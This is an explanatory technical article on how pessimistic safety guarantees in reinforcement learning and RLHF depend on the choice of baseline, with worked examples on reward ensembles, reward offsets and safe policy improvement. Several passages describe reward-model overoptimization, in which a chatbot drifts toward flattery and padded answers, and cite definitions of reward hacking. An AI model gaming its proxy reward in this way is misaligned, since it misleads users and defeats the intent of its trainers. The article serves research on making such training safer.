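# How pessimistic guarantees depend on a safe baseline policy or default action

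## What a pessimistic guarantee promises, and relative to what

An AI system that learns from data doesn't fully know how good its possible actions are. One way to make it safer is to have it evaluate each course of action under the least favourable state of the world consistent with its data, then choose the one that does best. Researchers call this pessimism, and they value it because it often comes with a proof that the system will not do badly. The proof usually compares the system with a baseline. For example, it may show that a dosing system does no worse than the doctors whose prescriptions it learned from, or that a chatbot does no worse than the version it started as. The usefulness of the proof therefore depends largely on how good the baseline is.

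### Value, proxies and overoptimization

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a review of how to learn policies from historical records alone, uses this standard definition of value.

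J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is an average over the possible random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the sum has one term, so the value is the average quality of its answers.

Ideally the reward would be what people want. Nobody knows how to write that down for something as open-ended as a conversation, so engineers optimize a measurable stand-in called a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and engineers train the chatbot to get high scores from that model.

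Optimizing a proxy hard enough makes true value start to fall, an effect called overoptimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower performance under a stronger "gold" model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists padded answers and flattery of the user among the symptoms. Checking the reward model's accuracy beforehand is not enough, because training shifts the chatbot towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good predictions on the old answers do not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones.

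*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a text generator that has three possible answers to a prompt. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the generator produces them with probability 49%, 49% and 2%. The proxy reward weights true acceptability at 60% and a spurious score at 40%, and the spurious score favors the rare third answer enough to rank it first. The proxy looks fine on ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so with enough optimization nearly all the probability ends up on the third answer. Average true acceptability falls from 0.743 in the untrained generator to 0.4 in the fully optimized one.

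### The best worst case

In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a general bound on what a decision-maker loses by maximizing an estimate of value instead of the true value. The loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small as long as at least one good option is not seriously underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate on any option. Underestimating most of the options may therefore do no harm, but a single large overestimate can cause a severe loss, because maximizing the estimate favors the overestimated option.

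Pessimism trades the costly error for the cheap one. Let H be the set of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. Each hypothesis M might be a candidate for the true reward function (a reward hypothesis) or a candidate account of how situations follow from actions. Write J_M(π) for the value policy π would have if M were true. The pessimistic choice is then

the policy π that maximizes [ the minimum of J_M(π) over all M in H ].

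With a single decision, this amounts to choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose one treatment looks excellent after three patients and another looks good after three thousand. The first has a much wider range of plausible values, so a pessimistic rule picks the second if its range starts higher. In RLHF, the set H is often a handful of separately trained reward models. Hahami and colleagues give an example with ten reward models, where eight score a suspect answer highly and two flag it. The answer passes if the scores are averaged, but taking the minimum follows the two models that flagged it.

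This works because the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, and the system chose it for having the highest lower bound. So the chosen option falls short of any rival by at most the gap between that rival's true value and its lower bound. This limit depends only on uncertainty about that rival, not about the thousands of other options.

That gap depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions a better policy π would take. A simple measure is the largest value of π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) over all situations s and actions a, where π_D is the policy that produced the data. The ratio is infinite if π takes an action that never occurs under π_D. Jiang and Xie show that methods that rely on their point estimates need data covering every candidate policy, which can be exponentially hard to obtain. Pessimistic methods need coverage only of the policy they are compared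 with.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data, even where the true value might be high. All of these proofs also require the truth to be in H, and no amount of caution removes that condition.

### Three forms of guarantee

Let π now be the policy the system ends up with. An absolute guarantee puts a floor under its value:

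J(π) ≥ c.

A regret guarantee limits its distance from the best possible policy, π*:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε.

A relative guarantee limits how far it can fall below a baseline π₀:

J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ε.

With full knowledge of the world, maximizing value, minimizing regret and maximizing improvement over a fixed baseline are the same task. Under pessimism, these objectives can favor different choices. Jiang and Xie give an example with two options, one of which has the higher worst-case value, so maximizing worst-case value means always choosing it. But both options have the same worst-case regret, and choosing between them at random halves it. The designer therefore has to decide whether to be pessimistic about value, regret or improvement over the baseline.

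Being pessimistic about the lead over the baseline means maximizing the minimum of J_M(π) − J_M(π₀). This has a convenient property. Under every hypothesis, the baseline's lead over itself is exactly zero. If the baseline is among the candidates, the winning policy must therefore have a worst-case lead of at least zero, and if the truth is in H the system really does no worse than π₀, with no margin to subtract. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds an algorithm on this fact, with the data-producing policy as baseline. Under its assumptions the guarantee survives any setting of the parameter that controls pessimism, whereas pessimism about raw value improves on the baseline only for certain settings. (Raw worst-case value has a further weakness: adding a constant to all the rewards under one hypothesis can change which policy wins.)

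Only the relative form addresses whether switching the system on made things worse, which is likely to be a cautious operator's first question. In the example with three answers, a policy that always gives the second answer is worth 0.6. It satisfies an absolute guarantee of 0.5 and, since the best policy is worth 0.9, a regret guarantee of 0.3. But it is 0.143 worse than the generator it replaced. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that much of the theoretical literature on misaligned AI has this problem, because results measured against the optimum cannot distinguish a beneficial outcome from a detrimental one.

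An absolute floor of c would guarantee that the system does better than the baseline if c were known to be above the baseline's value, but finding that out requires measuring the baseline, which turns the floor into a relative guarantee. A regret bound of ε guarantees that the system is at most ε worse than any baseline, because the best policy is at least as good as all of them. Reducing that margin to zero would require proving that the system has found an optimal policy, whereas a relative guarantee can have a margin of zero even when the system is far from optimal.

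A relative guarantee places no constraint on J(π₀) itself. If the original generator had always given the third answer, a new policy worth 0.4 would satisfy the guarantee. Conversely, a policy can do worse than its baseline without causing harm. Marklund and colleagues make this point about a definition of reward hacking as doing worse than a chosen reference policy, since the choice is free and the reference may be rather good. Their own proposal compares the outcome with the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent, which the designer doesn't control. Falling below that value still doesn't show how serious the harm is, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it without causing a catastrophe.

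### Four baselines

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recorded data. If a hospital trains a dosing system on ten years of its own prescriptions, the behaviour policy is its doctors' prescribing habits, including the bad ones.

A reference policy is one that training keeps the new policy close to. A company that wants a more helpful chatbot typically starts from a model that already imitates good answers, and penalizes the new version for drifting away from it. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which for a single prompt is

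KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

summed over all answers a, with the result in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Training then maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

A no-op, short for "no operation", is an action the designer defines as doing nothing. For a household robot, it might be staying on the charger. The result is close to Marklund and colleagues' world without the agent, but the two can differ because an idle robot can still block a doorway.

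The last of the four baselines is a human who can take over. When a driver-assistance system returns control because it can no longer detect the lane markings, its baseline is the driver, however attentive or distracted they are at that moment.

### Three jobs for one object

A baseline can serve as the zero point of a comparison, as π₀ does in the relative guarantee. It can also mark the region where the system treats its estimates as reliable, or serve as the fallback when the system is uncertain. A baseline that works well in one of these roles may work poorly in another.

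The KL penalty marks the trusted region. The reward model is presumably more reliable on answers the reference policy often gives, so staying near the reference keeps the policy where the scores are meaningful. (Quantilizers, agents that sample from the better-scoring part of a trusted distribution, rest on a similar idea.) Buckman and colleagues compare penalties for leaving the data policy with penalties for uncertainty itself, and show that the first are a crude special case of the second. A policy can be far from the data policy and still be well understood. With unlimited data, a method that only penalizes distance may never reach the best policy, while one that penalizes uncertainty can. The KL divergence also constrains the policy only loosely. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regularizer, and the example with three answers supports this. Switching entirely to the 2% answer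 gives a divergence of only ln 50, about 3.9 nats, and switching to a one-in-a-million answer would give about 13.8. Staying close to the reference is also different from being cautious about the reward. Hahami and colleagues tie the strengths of the two together for simplicity, but note that they play distinct roles and need not be equal.

Research on avoiding side effects, meaning unnecessary disturbances to an agent's surroundings, shows the difference between constraining an agent and scoring it. As Marklund and colleagues describe this research, the designer penalizes deviations from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline limits the agent's behaviour, but nobody claims that the agent's results should be judged against inaction.

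Designers nevertheless often use one object for several of these roles, for good mathematical reasons. Data from the behaviour policy cover that policy perfectly, so using it as the zero point removes one assumption from the proof. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a "safe mentor" as the fallback, handing it control whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold, and they also measure the agent's regret against the best such mentor.

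In practice, the reference policy is often not the policy that generated the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that earlier guarantees for preference training assumed that the reference policy either generated the data or was well covered by it. Developers commonly train a small model on comparisons between answers written by larger, proprietary models. The small model is then the reference, but the data come from other models, so the reward estimates may not be reliable near the reference.

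A reasonable zero point for measuring harm can be a terrible fallback action. For example, it is reasonable to count the harm that driving does relative to a stationary car, but very dangerous for a car to stop dead in the fast lane of a motorway.

How much protection a relative guarantee gives therefore depends on three questions. The first is what makes a baseline safe, since the proof takes the baseline's quality as given. The second is when inaction does harm, so that stopping, refusing or waiting is a bad choice. The third is whether choosing a baseline makes the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, any easier. It does not if identifying a safe baseline takes the same knowledge of human preferences that the designer lacked when writing the reward.

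## Proofs that worst-case reasoning over rewards needs a zero point

Taking the worst case over reward hypotheses makes sense only if a score of −3 means the same thing under every hypothesis. The comparisons that train a reward model don't establish this, because they determine the reward function only up to an added constant. The designer has to set each hypothesis's constant some other way, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

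### What comparisons leave open

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For answers A and B to a prompt x,

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Adding any number C(x) to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models across prompts, proves that the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers within a prompt are all identical before and after such a shift. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because C(x) cancels out of every one of them. Numerical ratings do help, since a model trained to predict ratings incurs a loss when its scores for a prompt drift away from the average rating.

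The constant C(x) usually doesn't matter. With one reward model, it changes neither the ranking of answers nor the result of training with a KL penalty. Averaging over several hypotheses also preserves the ranking, because a constant added to one hypothesis raises every option's average by the same amount. Taking the minimum over hypotheses can change the ranking, because the added constant can change which hypothesis gives the lowest score for some options but not others.

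### One patient and three choices

Suppose a medical system must pick one action for a patient, and two reward hypotheses remain. The patient minds side effects most under r₁ and the untreated illness most under r₂. The table gives the scores and several ways of taking the worst case, with the action each one picks in bold.

| Action | r₁ | r₂ | Worst score | Worst lead over doing nothing | Worst lead over usual treatment | Worst score after adding 8 to r₂ |
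|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −10 | −10 | **0** | −6 | −2 |
| Usual treatment | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 | **0** | **−1** |
| New treatment | −3 | −2 | **−3** | −3 | −2 | −3 |

If we maximize the worst-case absolute reward, we choose the new treatment. If we instead maximize the worst-case gain over doing nothing, we choose to do nothing, and if we maximize the worst-case gain over the usual treatment, we choose the usual treatment.

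The last column adds 8 to every score under r₂. This leaves the difference between any two actions unchanged, so no set of comparisons could distinguish the old r₂ from the new one. Yet the absolute rule switches from the new treatment to the usual one. In general, it picks the new treatment if the added constant is below 1, the usual treatment if it is between 1 and 9, and doing nothing if it is above 9. Adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest average score. If r₁ has a probability of 60%, the three actions average −4, −2.2 and −2.6, and adding 8 to r₂ raises all three by 3.2.

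Subtracting a baseline removes the arbitrariness. Let b be the baseline action, and shift each hypothesis M by its own constant k_M so that b gets the same score c under all of them. Then k_M = c − r_M(b), and after the shift the worst score of any action a is

min over M of [ r_M(a) + k_M ] = c + min over M of [ r_M(a) − r_M(b) ].

The right-hand side is the worst-case lead over b plus a constant that is the same for every action. Measuring against b therefore selects the same action as shifting the hypotheses until they assign the same reward to b. In the example, the hypotheses assign the same reward to doing nothing if r₂ goes up by 10, to the usual treatment if it goes up by 3, and to the new treatment if it goes down by 1. Each of these shifts lies in the range where the corresponding action is selected.

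Conversely, any set of constants corresponds to a comparison with some option, real or imaginary. With the original scores, the absolute rule compares every action with an imaginary option that scores 0 under both hypotheses, though nobody chose that option as the standard. It would be as good as doing nothing under r₁ and 2 points better than the new treatment under r₂.

Because the baseline's lead over itself is always 0, another action can replace it only by beating it under every hypothesis. Here r₁ and r₂ rank the three actions in opposite orders, so the system chooses whichever action the designer uses as the baseline. Decision theorists study this pattern as a preference for the status quo. Letting the system randomize doesn't change this, although the absolute rule would then mix the usual and new treatments in the ratio one to three. The choice of baseline matters most when the hypotheses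 disagree most, which is also when the system knows least about whether the baseline is good.

Minimizing worst-case regret also cancels the constants, because it compares each action with the best one under each hypothesis. It selects the usual treatment, which falls at most 2 points short of the best action, compared with 3 for the new treatment and 8 for doing nothing. But the best action changes from one hypothesis to the next, so minimizing regret doesn't guarantee doing at least as well as any particular action. For example, the usual treatment is worse than doing nothing under r₁.

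### An expert as the zero point

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, measure the worst case against a human or machine expert. Their system watches the expert act but never sees the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w that are never negative and sum to 1. Let μ(π) be the average discounted total of each feature under policy π, and μ_E the expert's totals. The apprentice looks for the policy that achieves

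v* = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ].

This is a zero-sum game in which the apprentice picks a policy, possibly a random mixture of several, and an adversary picks the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. If the adversary moves first, the apprentice can respond with an optimal policy for the chosen weights, which does at least as well as the expert. So v* is never negative. With enough demonstrations and computing time, their algorithm satisfies, with high probability,

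V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε.

An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so the apprentice performed about the same as the expert, even when the expert did poorly. Syed and Schapire's apprentice can do better because the designer has specified that more of each feature is good. If the designer is unsure whether more is good and includes a negated copy of every feature, v* falls to zero and the apprentice mimics the expert. Similarly, the hypotheses in the treatment example disagree about whether each change is an improvement.

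They tested this in a driving simulation. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. The earlier method reproduced those figures, while the new one drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. With a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions, the new method reduced them from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. The terrible baseline did little harm, but only because the designer had already marked collisions and leaving the road as bad, so the apprentice could improve on the bad expert under every remaining hypothesis about the reward.

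When no expert is available, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, which gives the absolute worst case. This also produced a safe driver in the simulation, but the result depends on how they coded the features. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature works the same way, and the three speeds score ½, ¾ and 1. Coding the speeds as 0, ¼ and ½ instead would leave the ranking of policies unchanged under any fixed weights. But the worst case would then be ¼ per step for driving at medium speed without accidents and ⅜ for driving fast and touching other cars a quarter of the time, so the absolute rule would rank the second policy higher. With an expert as the zero point, the new coding has no effect, because it lowers the expert's speed total by the same amount as the apprentice's.

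### Choosing an offset before planning

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) while trying to make robots cautious about badly written reward functions. Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot infers which true reward functions would have made the written one a sensible choice in the training environment. In their main example, the designer thinks only of dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that lava might exist. Every weight on lava fits the training environment equally well, so the robot keeps some hypotheses under which lava is terrible. It then samples from its hypotheses and plans for the worst one in the sample, which leads it to avoid the lava.

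They prove that adding a constant vector to all the features in the training environment leaves the inferred distribution over rewards unchanged. The inference therefore cannot supply the zero point that the planning step needs. Their appendix gives an example with two actions. If the features are shifted so that the second action's are all zero, that action scores 0 under every hypothesis, and the robot picks it unless the first action is better under all of them. Shifting by the first action's features would favor the first action instead. The zero of a feature scale is typically arbitrary, so they conclude that "Rewards need a reference point."

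They compared three ways of providing one:

- Setting the features of the initial state to zero makes the robot try to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely.
- Setting the average features from training to zero makes it fall back on reproducing what the written reward led to in the training environment.
- The last method subtracts from each hypothesis w the quantity log Z(w), the logarithm of the total of exp(w·φ) over all possible trajectories, where φ stands for a trajectory's features. This is a smoothed version of the best score available under w, so the method resembles minimizing worst-case regret.

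In a preliminary comparison, the training average worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it had taken before. Lava covered only 5% of the test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, and results from a small grid world are weak evidence about which offset would suit a different environment. Falling back on training behaviour also works only if that behaviour was good and is still possible. With any of these offsets, the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

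The later paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with the reward of some baseline features as one way to compute a risk-averse policy.

### A reference vector for coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bring the zero point into the theory of RLHF. They write the reward as θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features of answer a to prompt s, and θ is an unknown list of weights. From n comparisons they compute the best-fitting weights θ̂ and a matrix

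Σ = average of (φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀))(φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀))ᵀ,

which records the feature differences that the comparisons have tested. Their algorithm considers all weights within a distance f of θ̂. It measures that distance with Σ + λI, so the weights can vary more in directions that the comparisons tested less. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible. The algorithm then picks the policy π with the highest value of

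Ĵ(π) = min over θ of θ·(φ_π − v) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖,

where φ_π is the average feature list of π's answers and v is a reference vector. The first term on the right is the estimated lead over v. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, which is large when π differs from v in ways that the comparisons rarely tested.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

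J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π* − v)‖.

Here C is a constant, B limits the size of θ, and γ depends on how large the rewards can be. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the square root shrinks like 1/√n. The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and v. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which relying on θ̂ alone loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it uses. The pessimistic method's loss on that problem shrinks like 1/√n.

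A two-action example shows why v matters. Suppose the actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight. If v = 0, the last factor in the bound for the first action grows without limit as λ approaches zero, which makes the bound useless. If v = (1, 0), the shared feature cancels and the factor is at most 1. The shared feature plays the same role as the constant C(x) in the Bradley-Terry model.

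Subtracting v can change the pessimistic choice, because v also appears in the penalty. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not change the resulting policy, which is true of a system that maximizes θ̂·φ without a penalty. In the two-action example, let t be the first action's estimated lead over the second, and let λ be negligible. With v = (1, 0), the second action scores 0 and the first scores t − f, so the algorithm picks the first only if t is greater than f. With v = (1, 1), the first action scores 0 and the second scores −t − f, so the algorithm picks the first unless t is below −f. Whenever t is between −f and f, the algorithm therefore picks whichever action is the reference.

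Their rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data, so that the comparisons cover more of the differences from v. This does not ensure that v is safe. The theorem holds for every v, including one that describes a harmful answer or no possible answer. If most of the recorded answers flatter the user, the rule sets the zero point at flattery, and the algorithm can keep choosing flattering answers unless the data contain enough comparisons with better ones to shrink the penalty.

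Some pessimistic methods omit the reference vector. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, generate several answers to a prompt and pick the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. They assume that the comparisons vary in every feature direction, which rules out the two-action example. But adding the same vector to every answer's features would still alter the width of each answer's confidence interval while leaving all the comparisons unchanged, and this could change which answer they pick.

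Liu and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the difference between two answers' rewards, which is closer to what a relative guarantee needs. For answers from two different language models, their formula adds the variances of the two scores as if the errors were independent. But both scores come from the same estimated weights, so the variance of their difference depends only on the difference between the two feature lists, and any offset the lists share cancels.

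### Ensembles of reward models

The problem arises in practice when a company trains several reward models and combines their scores cautiously. Each model's scores can include their own constant for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that if these constants differ between models, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless.

Softer forms of pessimism have the same weakness. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that covers several common ways of combining K reward models:

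r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)] = −β log( (1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

An imagined adversary can shift weight towards the models that give an answer low scores, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The adversary's best response gives model i a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β). A very large β keeps the weights nearly equal, so r̃ is close to the mean score, and r̃ approaches the minimum as β approaches zero.

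Adding a constant c to every score from one model multiplies its term in the sum by exp(−c/β). A positive c therefore reduces the model's influence and a negative c increases it, although the model still ranks the answers in the same order. In a two-model ensemble of r₁ and r₂ from the treatment example, with β = 1, the new treatment scores −2.62 and the usual treatment −3.36, so the new treatment ranks first. Adding 8 to r₂ changes these scores to −2.31 and −0.31, and the usual treatment ranks first instead. In the score for the usual treatment, the weight on r₂ drops from 95% to less than 1%.

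Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, another rule that Hahami and colleagues recover from their formula, doesn't avoid the problem. Adding c to model j changes the sample variance for an answer by

2c(r_j − r̄)/(K − 1) + c²/K,

where r̄ is the mean score before the shift. The last term is the same for every answer, but the first is not. If c is positive, the penalty grows most for the answers that model j rates highest relative to the other models. Hahami and colleagues list two prerequisites for their formula, a genuine distribution over rewards and good calibration. When the rewards come from comparisons, it also needs a common zero point.

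Developers often centre the scores during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the sum of the scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. This pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero in every model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data efficiently, uses a similar term to centre an ensemble's predictions around zero. The stated purpose is to make the variance reflect real uncertainty instead of arbitrary offsets between the ensemble's members. Both penalties act on training prompts, so the offsets stay close to each other on a new prompt only if the centring generalizes.

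Centring also chooses a baseline, which is an average of the answers in the data. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues require the weights θ to sum to zero so that comparisons can identify them. If each action has its own feature, this sets the average reward across all actions to zero.

If the zero point is an average, the choice can depend on options that nobody would choose. Centring the treatment example on the average of the three actions selects the usual treatment. Adding a fourth action that scores −100 under r₁ and −2 under r₂ shifts the averages enough to select the new treatment instead, even though the fourth action is never better than the new treatment. A designer can avoid this by choosing a specific reference answer for each prompt and subtracting each model's score for it from that model's other scores. Every model in the ensemble then scores the reference answer at zero, and adding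 or removing other answers no longer moves the zero point.

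## Theorems anchored to recorded behaviour

A hospital can't let a dosing system experiment on patients, but it has years of records that list each patient's condition, the dose a doctor chose and the outcome. Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of records like these. The behaviour policy, which is how the doctors in the records chose doses, is a natural baseline because the records contain more information about it than about any other policy, and because the hospital would otherwise keep using it. Several theorems show that a system can learn from such records and do no worse than the behaviour policy, up to a stated margin.

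### Why untested actions look too good

Suppose 10,000 patients in the records had the usual treatment, which works for 70% of them. The records also include one patient for each of 50 other treatments, all of which work half the time. A treatment with one patient has a recorded success rate of either 0% or 100%, and the chance that all 50 failed is about one in a quadrillion, so at least one almost certainly has a recorded rate of 100%. A system that picks the treatment with the highest recorded rate will choose one of these, and the actual success rate will fall from 70% to 50%. More records of the usual treatment wouldn't help, because the errors are in the estimates for the other treatments.

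Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real problems, as in this example, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is never enough data to check most of them. A system that picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore probably pick a bad one that it has overestimated. In the example, choosing the treatment with the highest lower confidence bound prevents this. A standard bound that holds for all 51 treatments at once with 95% probability puts the usual treatment's success rate at 68% or more, while the lower bound for the treatments with one patient is zero.

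Overestimates spread when decisions come in sequence. Many methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it. If the system has no data on that following action, it has to extrapolate the action's value, and an overestimate also inflates the estimates for every action that leads to it.

The hospital could try to test a candidate policy on the records before using it. The simplest way is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded cases in which the doctors chose as the candidate would have. Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data this needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the behaviour policy picks at random between two actions and each patient needs 20 decisions, only about one record in a million matches a given candidate on all 20.

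### Coverage of a single policy

Methods that estimate values step by step don't need whole records to match. They need data on the situations and actions that the candidate would encounter. Jiang and Xie measure this with

C_π = the maximum of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a) over all situations s and actions a,

where d_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in situation s, and d_D(s, a) is the share of the data with that situation and action. A system that simply maximizes its estimates needs data covering every candidate policy, as noted earlier, so its error bound contains the largest C_π of any of them. If every decision splits the future into two branches that never rejoin, 20 decisions lead to more than a million endpoints, and no dataset can give each of them more than a small share.

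Pessimism replaces that maximum with the coverage of one policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

for any comparison policy π. Here V_max is the largest value a policy can have, n is the number of records, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and candidate policies. The proof requires F to contain the true value function of every candidate, along with a stronger condition for π. If C_π is 100 times larger, the system needs 100 times as many records for the same bound.

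The behaviour policy has a C_π of 1, the lowest possible, so this bound is tightest when the comparison is with recorded behaviour. But C_π depends only on how often the data contain each action, so records of harmful treatment can cover a harmful policy perfectly.

### Safe policy improvement

Researchers use the term safe policy improvement for a relative guarantee against the behaviour policy π_D that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ,

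J(π) ≥ J(π_D) − ζ.

The margin ζ is the loss the designer will accept, and δ is the chance that the records are too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, set out a common way to pursue this. The system first builds a model of the environment from the frequencies and average rewards in the records. It then considers every model whose transition probabilities for action a in situation s differ from the recorded frequencies by a total of at most

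e_P(s, a) = √( (2/N) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ),

where N is the number of times the records contain that action in that situation, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. With ten situations, four actions and δ = 5%, it takes about 2,900 records of an action in one situation to bring this radius down to 0.1. The system then looks for a policy that is at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy under every model in the set.

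Since J is an average over everyone the system treats, a policy can satisfy the guarantee while doing worse than the doctors for some groups of patients.

### Comparing both policies under the same model

One way to check a new policy is to accept it only if its lowest plausible value is above the baseline's highest plausible value. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that this is much too strict, because with enough uncertainty the baseline would fail the test against itself. They instead maximize the new policy's worst-case lead over the baseline, evaluating both policies under the same model each time. They take the reward as known, so the models differ only in how actions change the situation.

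Their example has two decisions. At the first, the model is precise and the baseline makes a mistake that loses 1 point. At the second, the baseline already takes the best action, but nobody knows whether the outcome will be very good or very bad. An improved policy corrects the first decision and keeps the baseline's action at the second.

| | Value if the outcome is good | Value if the outcome is bad |
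|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Improved policy | 11 | −9 |
| Lead over the baseline | 1 | 1 |

The strict test rejects the improved policy because −9 is less than 10, even though that policy beats the baseline by 1 under both models. The uncertain outcome affects both policies equally, so it cancels when we subtract, just as arbitrary reward constants do. The same objective lets a system change the baseline in situations it can model accurately and keep it elsewhere, whereas earlier methods either adopted a new policy or returned the baseline unchanged.

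The best solution may have to be random. Suppose there are two ways of changing the baseline. One gains 1 point under the first model and nothing under the second, and the other does the reverse. Either change alone has a worst-case lead of zero. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average lead of ½ under both models, because one of the changes helps under each model. Buckman and colleagues also find that pessimistic methods often favor random policies, and describe this as hedging. But the gain is only an average, and any particular patient may get the treatment that doesn't help.

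Petrik and colleagues also limit how far their solution can be from the optimal policy. The shortfall is at most the smaller of two quantities:

- the baseline's own shortfall
- 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two average model errors, one over the situations and actions that the optimal policy encounters and one over those that the baseline encounters.

Here R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With γ = 0.95, the multiplier in the second quantity is 760 R_max, while the values of two policies can differ by at most 40 R_max. So this part of the bound is informative only if the two errors sum to less than about 0.05. With less accurate models, the bound guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the baseline.

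Finding the solution is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even computing the worst-case lead of one given policy is NP-hard. The worst model is the one in which the new policy does worst relative to the baseline, but the two policies may pass through the same situations, so a change that hurts one can hurt the other. Petrik and colleagues prove the result by showing that a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve a notoriously hard class of logic puzzles.

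The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, because the baseline's value is then the same under every model and the system only needs to maximize the new policy's worst-case value. Petrik and colleagues build a practical algorithm by treating the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact. This is a reasonable approximation when the baseline produced plenty of data. But the estimates always contain some error, so the true model may be outside the set the algorithm considers, in which case the proof of safety does not strictly apply.

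### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues developed a simpler method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. As Nadjahi and colleagues describe it, the designer sets a minimum number of records. If an action has fewer records than the minimum in some situation, the new policy gives it the same probability as the behaviour policy did. The system can optimize how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions.

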